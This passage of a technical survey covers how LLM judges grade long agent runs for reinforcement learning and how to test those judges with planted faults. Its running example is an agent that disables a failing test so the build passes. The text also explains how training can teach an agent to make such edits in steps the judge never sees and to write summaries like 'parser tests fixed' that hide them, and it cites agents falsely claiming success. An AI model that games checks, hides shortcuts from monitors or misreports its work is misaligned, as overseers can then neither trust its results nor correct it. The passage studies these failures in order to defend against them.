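If a judge overlooks the disabled test during a benchmark, one score comes out too high, but during training the same mistake makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever the judge approved. The judge also gives one verdict on the whole run, while training has to adjust individual actions, so the developer needs a way to spread that verdict across 200 steps.

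### One verdict for hundreds of steps

A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If run i receives the reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one.

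Suppose the agent tries to repair the build four times. Run A fixes the fault, run B disables the test, and runs C and D end with a failing test suite. The table shows each run's reward and advantage.

| Run | Judge checks only the final suite | Judge also catches the disabled test |
|---|---|---|
| A: repairs the fault | 1, +1.00 | 1, +1.73 |
| B: disables the test | 1, +1.00 | 0, −0.58 |
| C: fails | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.58 |
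| D: fails | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.58 |

In the middle column, training reinforces run B's edit at step 37 as strongly as run A's real repair. In the right column, training discourages that edit but also discourages the real repairs run B made afterwards.

Some of this evens out over many runs, because an action that makes no difference turns up in good and bad runs alike. But if half of all runs include an action that raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, that difference reaches two standard errors only after about 10,000 runs.

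The method also learns nothing from a group in which every run gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This is common early in training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts at several long tasks from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They found that 96.5% of the attempts failed and 85.6% of the groups contained no success.

### Training across summaries

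An agent that compacts its history never has the whole run in its context, so the trainer can't treat the run as one continuous text. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the run at the summaries. Its web-search agents have a context window of 32,000 tokens. When the history approaches that limit, a separate model summarizes it, and the agent continues from the original question and the summary. A run with K summaries becomes K + 1 training segments. A model judge compares the final answer with the correct one, and every segment receives the advantage of the whole run. If the build repair had three summaries and passed, all four of its segments would get the same positive advantage, including the first, which contains step 37.

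The agent can learn this way to work from summaries and to collect information that summarizes well. It doesn't learn to write summaries, because the summary is part of its input and training adjusts only what the agent writes. The summarizer learned separately, by imitating more than 9,000 summaries from a larger model.

Wu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes on 1,000 questions. The fairest comparison is between agents trained with summaries and agents that had ordinary GRPO training and received summaries only at test time. Those trained with summaries scored 2.4 points higher on average across the three sizes and three benchmarks. At 30 billion parameters, training with summaries raised the score on Chinese web-search questions from 29.3% to 33.3% but left it at 48.5% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The agents trained with summaries could also make 60 tool calls per training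 run instead of 40, which may explain some of the difference.

The published objective gives each segment equal weight, so a run with four segments affects the update four times as much as a run with one. Wrongly approving a long run therefore harms training more than wrongly approving a short one.

In Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *InftyThink+*, the model writes its own summaries while it reasons about mathematics problems, and these count as its output. All rounds of a solution share one advantage, so training also reinforces summaries that lead to correct answers. The reward for a correct answer shrinks as the number of rounds n approaches the limit φ:

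R = 1 − ((n − 1)/φ)².

With a limit of five rounds, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. Wrong answers earn nothing, so stopping early increases the reward only if the answer is right. Yan and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 21% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 9% more than with conventional reinforcement learning.

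This reward favors summaries that help the model finish, which is enough for a mathematics problem. A judge of the build repair also needs to know what the agent did to the tests. The agent can finish with a summary that says only "parser tests fixed", so the reward doesn't encourage it to mention that it disabled one of them. Training an agent's summaries for success may therefore not make them better evidence for a judge.

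*SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to assign credit more precisely. Its planner delegates subtasks and sees only the reports that come back. To estimate how good a planning decision was, the method finds runs with matching subtasks and reports up to that point, then compares the final results of those that chose differently next. On text tasks, this and the method's other changes raised a small model's average accuracy by 4.48 points over the best alternative training method.

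The comparison assumes that runs with matching reports are in the same situation. Suppose an agent fixes the parser tests in one run and disables them in another, but reports "parser tests fixed" in both. The method treats the next decisions in the two runs as alternatives from the same position, so the credit for those decisions mixes the results of two different situations.

### Scoring steps from a running summary

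A process reward model scores intermediate steps, so the credit can go to the step that earned it. On a long run it has the same trouble reading the history as any other judge. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, trained one model to score the next step and to maintain the summary from which it scores. For each step of a web-search task:

1. The agent proposes four possible next steps.
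2. PRInTS reads the question, its summary so far, the latest tool output and one proposed step, then writes an analysis and a score. It does this for each proposal.
3. The agent takes the step with the highest score.
4. PRInTS updates the summary.

The input stays short however long the run gets.

The training scores come from continuations, like the automatic step scores described earlier, but they measure the change that a step makes. If m_{t−1} and m_t are the shares of M continuations that reach the correct answer from before and after the step, the score is

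g_t = (m_t − m_{t−1}) · M/2.

With eight continuations, the scale runs from −4 to 4, and a step scores 1.5 if it raises the number of successes from three to six. Qwen3-32B produced the continuations and example summaries. PRInTS has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a little over 2,000 pairs of better and worse steps. Its training alternated between imitating the summaries and predicting the scores.

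With its guidance, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy across seven groups of tasks rose from 29.5% to 38.8%, and that of Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent specialized in this kind of work, rose from 62.9% to 66.8%. The researchers also used the same data and base model to rebuild an earlier design that labels each step only as good or bad. That version raised Qwen3-32B's average to 31.0%.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the summary with parts of the original record. The table gives Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on a subset of the tasks, where it scored 36.0% without guidance.

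| What the scorer reads besides the proposed step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last step | 42.2% |
| Last two steps | 44.1% |
| Last four steps | 39.9% |
| Full history | 39.5% |
| Running summary | 47.2% |

The full history contains everything the summary was based on, so the full history's low score must come from the scorer reading it poorly. Part of the summary's lead may come from practice, if the scorer learned to score from summaries and was then given raw history. On FRAMES, one of the two benchmarks in this comparison, the last two steps scored higher than the summary, 61.0% to 58.7%.

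The scores seem to be less reliable when the agent has many proposals to choose from. With Tongyi DeepResearch on the middle level of GAIA, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with two proposals, 3.8 with four and 8.9 with eight, then declined with sixteen. Lee and colleagues think that a larger set is more likely to include a step that only looks informative. PRInTS would then score more searching higher than a proposal that gave the correct answer, and the agent would run out of steps. Picking the highest of sixteen scores brought out the scorer's mistakes even without training, which selects much harder for high scores.

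The researchers used PRInTS only to choose steps and left its use as a training reward for future work. As a reward, it would also have the flaw of scores based on continuations, which rate disabling the test as a good step when the final check only runs the suite.

### Step rewards from a checklist

TRCA avoids both the long history and the continuations. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task, with three kinds of items:

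- evidence items, for revealing information that the task needs;
- execution items, for completing a requirement or a subgoal;
- invalidity items, for actions that the environment can't parse or carry out.

During training, the method checks each step against the list without calling a judge model, using the state before the step, the action and the state after it. Each satisfied evidence or execution item adds to the step's reward, and each satisfied invalidity item subtracts from it. A second reward counts an evidence or execution item only the first time the agent satisfies it. The method combines the two rewards with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and adds the result to the reward for the final outcome.

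The second reward is meant to stop the agent from collecting credit repeatedly for the same thing, but it doesn't prevent this completely. Suppose the build repair has four execution items worth 0.25 each, one of which is "the test suite passes". The first passing run earns 0.25. Each later passing run still earns 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so 20 needless reruns would earn as much as completing the whole list, unless another item penalizes them.

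Zhang and colleagues tested TRCA on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GraphGPO, the best earlier method | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 94.5% | 83.8% |

The lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the lead over GRPO is clear on both benchmarks. Removing either step reward hurt the results, and removing the one for new progress hurt them more. In failed runs, human annotators and a model judge found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions, which explains why step rewards help when successes are rare.

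When no run in a group succeeds, the checklist supplies the entire training signal. Its omissions therefore matter most early in training, when such groups are most common. For example, disabling a test is a valid command, so an item that penalizes invalid commands wouldn't apply, and the agent would still satisfy an item that rewards running the tests the next time it ran the suite. The checklist needs an item that explicitly penalizes disabling tests.

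### Teaching from hindsight

A judge that has seen how a run turned out can tell more about an early step than the agent could when taking it. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this hindsight to adjust the size of each update. A teacher, a recent copy of the agent, sees extra information, such as the environment's response to an action. If that information makes the teacher more likely to choose the same action, training reinforces it more in a successful run and discourages it less in a failed one.

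The reward still determines whether a step is reinforced or penalized. If the weights can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and run B passes with an advantage of +1, hindsight about the disabled test can reduce the reinforcement of step 37 to 0.8 but can't turn it into a penalty. A second, smaller part of the training moves the agent's actions directly towards the teacher's, and its influence fades during training.

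In one experiment directly relevant to summaries, Li and colleagues had a judge read a whole run and write a short diagnosis, which the teacher then used as its hindsight. They compared two judges: Kimi-K2.6, which has a context window of 256,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they limited to 32,000. They used the same agent throughout.

| What the teacher sees | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
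|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Environment's immediate response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Kimi's diagnosis | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen's diagnosis | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Kimi's diagnosis, also based on a successful run | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen's diagnosis, also based on a successful run | 76.7% | 68.8% |

The researchers suggest that Qwen's shorter window made it lose evidence on WebShop, where the pages are long. But Kimi's lead is about as large on ALFWorld, where the observations are short, so Kimi probably leads mostly because it is a much stronger model. Testing Kimi on both the full runs and versions cut to 32,000 tokens would show how much the window matters.

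A capable judge can evidently write a diagnosis good enough for an agent to learn from. The experiment measured only how well the agent did afterwards, so it doesn't show that the diagnosis is faithful. A diagnosis could omit the disabled test and still help an agent pass more suites. The environment's immediate response, which no model had rewritten, also worked better than either judge's diagnosis of the run alone.

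Showing the teacher everything that happened after an action led to lower scores (83.1% on ALFWorld and 76.6% on WebShop) than showing it only the immediate response. Later events have many causes, so they are weak evidence about any one action.

### When a shortcut pays

These methods reinforce whatever behavior is rewarded. By the same-view argument, the judge can't penalize conduct that leaves no trace in its view. If that conduct also makes success more likely, training will make it more common.

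Suppose an honest attempt at the build repair succeeds 40% of the time, and disabling the test raises this to 90%. The judge catches a share d of the shortcut runs that would otherwise have passed, and these earn nothing. The shortcut has the higher expected reward as long as

0.9 · (1 − d) > 0.4,

which means whenever d is below 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 56%. A judge that catches half of the disabled tests still leaves the shortcut with an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for honest work. Training would move towards the shortcut more slowly than if the judge caught none, perhaps at a tenth of the speed, but in the same direction.

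How good the judge has to be depends on how well the agent can do the task honestly:

| Honest success rate | Share of shortcuts the judge must catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |

The incentive to take shortcuts is therefore strongest on hard tasks and early in training, and a judge that is good enough for easy tasks may fall far short on hard ones. False alarms further raise the share of shortcuts the judge must catch. If it also rejects 10% of honest successes, it has to catch 60% of the shortcuts in the 40% row.

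The detection rate can also fall during training. Suppose the judge always sees the same half of the steps and catches every disabled test among them. If the agent initially disables tests at random points, the judge catches half. Among the runs that disable a test, only those that do it in a hidden step earn rewards, so training makes the agent more likely to disable tests in hidden steps. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know which steps the judge sees and doesn't intend to hide anything.

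### Random errors and blind spots

A judge can be wrong fairly often without teaching the agent anything bad, as long as its errors don't depend on what the agent did. For example, suppose a judge sees everything but reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time. Honest runs, which deserve a reward 40% of the time, get one in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of cases. Shortcut runs, which never deserve one, get one in 20%. Honest work still earns more, but the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, and it takes roughly five times as many runs to distinguish the difference from chance.

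A second judge might be right about everything except disabled tests, which it never notices. If the agent disables a test in 1% of its runs, this judge is more than 99% accurate. But those runs earn an average reward of 0.9 and honest runs earn 0.4, so training makes disabling tests more common. Once the agent does it in 95% of runs, the judge is wrong about 86% of all runs. The first judge, which is right 80% of the time, is much safer to train on.

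A judge that catches a random 30% of disabled tests still errs in favor of agents that disable them. For training, this counts as a blind spot, because disabling tests raises the agent's expected reward unless the judge catches at least 56% of cases. Similarly, a judge that prefers needless tool calls will train the agent to make them. Averaging several verdicts from the judge reduces random errors, but it can't recover information missing from the record the judge sees.

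Random errors still use up computation and make training less stable. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and the judge passes one by mistake. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. With the 20% error rate above, 83% of groups where all eight attempts fail would contain at least one mistaken pass. The resulting updates point in no consistent direction, so they should mostly cancel out over a long training run.

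Lee and colleagues tested a remedy for this kind of noise. They gave less weight to training pairs in which the two steps had nearly the same score, because the label for the better step could easily be wrong. This raised accuracy slightly, from 46.2% to 47.2%. The method would not help with a blind spot, where the worse step can score much higher than the better one.

### Reducing the reward for unseen shortcuts

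Three remedies seem promising: auditing some runs in full, varying what the judge sees, and withholding the reward when evidence is missing. The experiments above measure how often agents succeed, not how many successes came from shortcuts, so they don't show how well any of these remedies works. The estimates below come from arithmetic, not from training results.

With random audits, the judge reads a random share of the runs in full and sees only the short view of the rest. Suppose the short view never shows the disabled test and a full reading catches it 90% of the time. To catch 56% overall, the developer would have to audit 62% of the runs, which saves little reading. Penalizing a caught shortcut more than an ordinary failure lowers the share it has to audit. If a caught run gets −4 instead of 0, the judge only has to catch 11% of the shortcuts, so auditing about 12% of the runs is enough.

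GRPO weakens such penalties, however, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with three successes, four honest failures and one run scored −4 for a caught shortcut, the shortcut run's advantage is −2.52 and each honest failure's is +0.08, so training would slightly reinforce the failures. No run in a group of eight can get less than −2.65, however large the penalty. Leaving out the division avoids this limit. A large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful, so a person or a program should confirm the violation before the penalty is applied.

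Varying what the judge reads means that no part of the run is always hidden. If the judge reads a different random quarter of the build repair each time, it sees step 37 in about a quarter of the runs, and moving the edit elsewhere doesn't help the agent. But without a penalty, that chance is too low to stop the shortcut from raising the agent's expected reward. Reading a quarter of the runs in full would take just as many tokens and can show whether the agent later restored the test. Switching between kinds of evidence, such as the changed files, the commands and the test logs, is probably more useful than switching between parts of the log.

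Withholding the reward when evidence is missing helps only if shortcuts make the evidence more likely to be missing. If the judge lacks evidence in 30% of honest runs and 30% of shortcut runs, average rewards fall from 0.40 to 0.28 for honest work and from 0.90 to 0.63 for the shortcut, so training still favors the shortcut. Requiring a specific piece of evidence that a shortcut run can't supply, such as a list showing that every original test still runs, works much better. The harness should produce that list, because if the agent writes it, training will reward convincing lists whether or not they are true.

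Leaving unclear runs out of training could teach the agent to leave unclear records, because a failing run with an unclear record would then receive no negative advantage. A developer might still prefer this to giving unclear runs zero reward, to avoid punishing honest work.

Using different judges for training and evaluation is a weaker safeguard, but developers already use it. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to replicate research papers, and its attempts were so long that they had to cut each one into overlapping pieces. The open model gpt-oss-120b graded the code during training, while PaperBench's official judge is o3-mini. Liu and colleagues chose the open model to save money and to avoid training directly against the official judge. The agent's score rose by 6.67 points during reinforcement learning, to 62.59%. If the agent had only learned to score well with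 gpt-oss-120b, a different judge would be less likely to show a gain. But a second judge can't reveal a fault that neither judge can see, and here both grade the submitted work rather than the record of how the agent produced it.

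## Testing a judge before relying on it

A developer can look for a judge's blind spots by planting known faults in good runs and checking whether the judge flags them. When the judge misses a fault, the same test can show whether the record it received left out the evidence or the judge failed to recognize it.

### Planting faults in clean runs

The test has five steps:

1. Collect runs without faults.
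2. Copy each run and insert one fault, recording its type and position.
3. Shorten both versions with the same program or summarizer, at the same settings, that the judge will depend on in use.
4. Have the judge grade each version in a separate request.
5. Subtract the rate at which it flags the clean versions from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones.

The result is called paired discrimination, Δ. If the judge flags only the faulty version in b₁₀ of n pairs and only the clean version in b₀₁, then

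Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n.

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

For the build repair, the developer takes an honest run and inserts an edit that disables a test. Making one copy each with the edit at step 20, 100 and 180 shows whether the judge's verdict depends on where the edit occurs. The developer has to insert the edit before shortening the record, because adding it afterward would guarantee that the judge sees it.

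*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a run. Four change a tool call by giving it a wrong value, swapping in another tool, removing a required argument or adding a meaningless one. Another four insert an invented call, remove an intermediate step, cut the run off halfway or pad it with repeated steps. The ninth alters a tool's result. The published results cover only text answers, so they don't show how well judges detect this damage in agent runs. Some of the changes may be harmless. For example, a tool might ignore a meaningless argument, so the developer should check that each change deserves a lower grade.

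The rest of the record has to be consistent with the planted fault. If a test is disabled from step 37 onward, the later logs should show it as skipped. Mohammadi replays the edited list of actions in a fresh environment so that every tool output is genuine. Even so, 75 of the 300 faulty runs in that study contain an unintended clue. In those runs, the agent refunds the full price of an order, but its reply still states the lower amount it was authorized to refund.

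The clean runs need checking too. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted faults in the runs of agents that work with patients' health records. A run counted as clean only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The grader alone would not have been enough, since it accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check. The study also included 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to test whether the judges reacted to the editing itself, and they mostly did not.

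### The support-desk experiment

Mohammadi's test set, trajectory-judge, has 400 runs from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. The payment tool works even if the agent skips the eligibility check, so an agent can break the rules and still get the right result. There are 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six faults. The labels are exact because a program planted every fault.

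The main judge was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, an older open model. In one setup it received only the customer's request and the final reply, and judged whether the reply resolved the request. In the other it received the whole run and had to check each step. The table shows how often it flagged each kind of run, with Δ in parentheses.

| Planted fault | Request and reply only | All steps |
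|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Skips the eligibility check | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before resolving the case | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |
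| None (clean run) | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so by the same-view argument the judge that saw only the reply could not detect them. Its apparent detection rates of 34–76% are the rates at which it flagged the matching clean runs. It tended to flag any run that ended in a refund, including 23 of the 34 clean ones. It seemed to catch the third and fourth faults so often because they occur only in refund cases. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rate for these four faults fell to 20–26%, although the judge's input was the same.

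With all the steps and the instruction to check them, the judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs (the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate goes up to 3.6%). But it missed most of the invented promises. It caught all eight that offered the customer a voucher but only one of the other 42, which included a promise that a courier would collect the item. The judge evidently didn't compare the reply with the steps, even though it could see them.

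Recall alone can be misleading. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean one.

The setting is artificial. The clean runs have only six steps and the judge saw them uncut, so the results don't show how well a judge does on 200-step runs or shortened records. Each faulty run also has only one planted fault. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model play the agent in another 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker flagged 13 of them, all for stopping too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, while none of the planted early stops did. The zeros in the table would hold for any judge that saw only the request and reply, but the other figures may not carry over to other models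 or tasks.

### Changing only the view

Ghafouri used the same method on more realistic material. The 193 clean runs include 137 by actual agents, and the 416 planted faults include wrong patients, tenfold dosing errors and lab values the agent misreported. Six open-weight models judged every run from four views. The table gives the models' average results when they were told to check each step.

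| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the tool outputs | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The second row is similar to observation masking, which hurt these judges far more than it hurt most agents. Without the outputs, the judges missed many more faults and flagged over five times as many clean runs, perhaps because they treated missing evidence as a sign of trouble. Masking might do less harm when judging coding runs, where the agent's edits show more of what happened.

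Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported lab values by 0.18. A judge may rely too much on the agent's account of what a tool returned.

### Separating lost evidence from missed evidence

A low Δ can come from the view or from the judge, and the two need different repairs. Let s be the share of planted faults that survive the shortening, c the share of surviving faults that the judge flags, and f the share of clean runs it flags. If the judge treats a run whose fault has disappeared like a clean one, then

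recall = s·c + (1 − s)·f

Δ = recall − f = s·(c − f).

With s = 0.7, c = 0.8 and f = 0.1, recall is 59% and Δ is 0.49. Three percentage points of that recall come from runs the judge flagged without being able to see the fault. Even a perfect judge could not get a Δ above 0.7 from this view.

| Change | s | c | f | Recall | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59% | 0.49 |
| The view keeps more faults | 90% | 80% | 10% | 73% | 0.63 |
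| The judge recognizes more of the faults it sees | 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.56 |
| The judge flags fewer clean runs | 70% | 80% | 2% | 57% | 0.55 |
| The judge becomes more suspicious of everything | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.49 |

In the last row, recall rises by ten points although the judge is no better at telling faulty runs from clean ones. In the row above, the judge gets better at this, but recall falls slightly.

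If a cutting rule shortened the records, a program can measure s by searching the text that remains. For summaries, a reader has to measure s, and should not count a phrase like "cleaned up the parser tests" as a mention of the disabled test. If s is low, the developer has to change the cutting rule or the summarizer.

If c is low, the developer can show the judge just the few steps around the fault. If the judge flags the fault there but misses it in the normal view, the length is probably the problem. If it misses the fault in both, the more likely cause is the instructions or the model. Mohammadi found that instructions can matter a lot. When the 14-billion-parameter judge saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply, its Δ on the four hidden faults was 0.69 instead of 1.00. Some judges also identify a problem but pass the run anyway. In 9 of 40 passing verdicts that Ghafouri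 reviewed, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

Adding more judges raises c less than one might expect, because judges often miss the same faults. Taking the majority of three verdicts from Mohammadi's step-checking judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain. Combining Ghafouri's six models raised Δ from 0.81 for the best single model to about 0.85. Adding a rule-based checker helped more, raising the share of clinical faults detected from 87% with a majority of the judges alone to 97%. The checker couldn't raise any false alarms in this test, though, because Ghafouri had kept only clean runs that passed it.

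In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) also kept the runs fixed and changed only the view. In 216 of their 312 simulated workflows, one component passes on a wrong reference, causing a later step to update the wrong record. Five frontier models had to detect the failure and name the step that introduced it. With the full record, they named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. All five had the same evidence, so the spread reflects differences between the models. When the view left out the content of the agents' decisions, every model scored zero.

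With some of the reduced views, models still detected failures with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, but none found the right step in more than 0.5% of cases. A developer who tested only detection would have concluded that these views lost nothing important. Detection was easy in this benchmark because a check at the end of each workflow recorded the failure, whereas the disabled test in the build repair would leave no such record.

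Zhu and Pu also tested whether models would avoid naming a faulty step when the evidence didn't identify one. They made pairs of runs that had different faulty steps but produced the same view, so any answer naming one step was unsupported. Telling the models to answer only if the evidence was sufficient reduced these unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models. The other two still named a step every time. Developers who plan to let a judge answer "can't tell" may want to test whether it ever does.

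### Comparing the judge with people

To test a judge on natural errors as well as planted ones, the developer needs real runs that people have graded. *AgentRewardBench* has 1,302 of them, by four web agents on five benchmarks. For each run, experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or kept repeating itself. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

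None of the 12 judges in the original study had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs they passed were failures. The best, GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs. The benchmarks' own scripts reached 83.8% precision but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One script rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park.

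The study's own judge design reads the agent's reasoning and actions but sees only the last page. The researchers varied how GPT-4o mini saw that page:

| Form of the last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of runs the judge passed for each real success. The ratio is about 1.4 with the page text and 1.2 with the screenshot, so the page text raised recall partly by making the judge more lenient. With the screenshot, the judge passed about as many runs as it did without any page, but more of them were real successes. The differences are small, and a stronger model might give different results.

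Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer judges on 292 of the benchmark's runs:

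| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6 | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |

These judges are stricter than GPT-4o was, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and the selection of runs differ. The percentages fit a sample of 92 successes and 200 failures, with Opus passing about 50 of the successes and 6 of the failures. Its passes are therefore fairly safe to use as training examples, but it would greatly underestimate an agent's success rate.

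AUROC is the probability that the judge scores a random success higher than a random failure, so it doesn't depend on where the developer sets the pass mark. Opus has an AUROC of 0.933, which means it ranks runs well, and a lower pass mark would probably recover many of the successes it rejected. The four judges are much worse at noticing side effects, and none had an F1 score above 34% on that task.

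For phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison with human labels.

### How many runs the test needs

If the judge in the example above flags only the faulty version in 52 of 100 pairs and only the clean version in 3, Δ has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a judge that can't detect the fault at all, but not to choose between two similar judges. The developer also needs enough pairs for each type of fault and each depth, because an average can hide a type that the judge never catches.

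The clean runs often need the larger sample, because faults are usually much rarer in use than in the test. If a share q of runs contains a fault, the share of the judge's flags that are correct is

q·recall / (q·recall + (1 − q)·f).

Ghafouri estimates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs had a fault, and 63% if 5% of runs did. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its actual false-alarm rate might still be 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its warnings would be correct if 5% of runs had a fault.

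### What to publish with a judge's score

Anyone who reports a judge's accuracy should publish four other things with it:

- **The view.** Readers need to know what the judge received and how the developer shortened it. The instructions, the model and the software version belong here too, since each can change the verdicts.
- **The share of the run it kept.** This should include both the share of tokens and the share of planted faults that survived, because a view with 20% of the tokens might contain nearly all of the faults or almost none.
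- **Accuracy by length.** Each length range needs its number of runs and the accuracy of guessing, as in the curves described earlier.
- **Flag rates on clean runs.** These should stand next to the flag rates on the faulty versions of the same runs, separately for each type of fault.

For the build repair, such a report might state that the judge saw all the agent's actions and the last ten tool outputs, about a fifth of the tokens, and that 70% of the planted faults remained in this shortened record. It would also state that the judge flagged 59% of the faulty runs and 10% of the clean ones, and give the same figures for runs of 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. LiteTrajEval's published results couldn't supply the last item on the list because every run in its test had failed.
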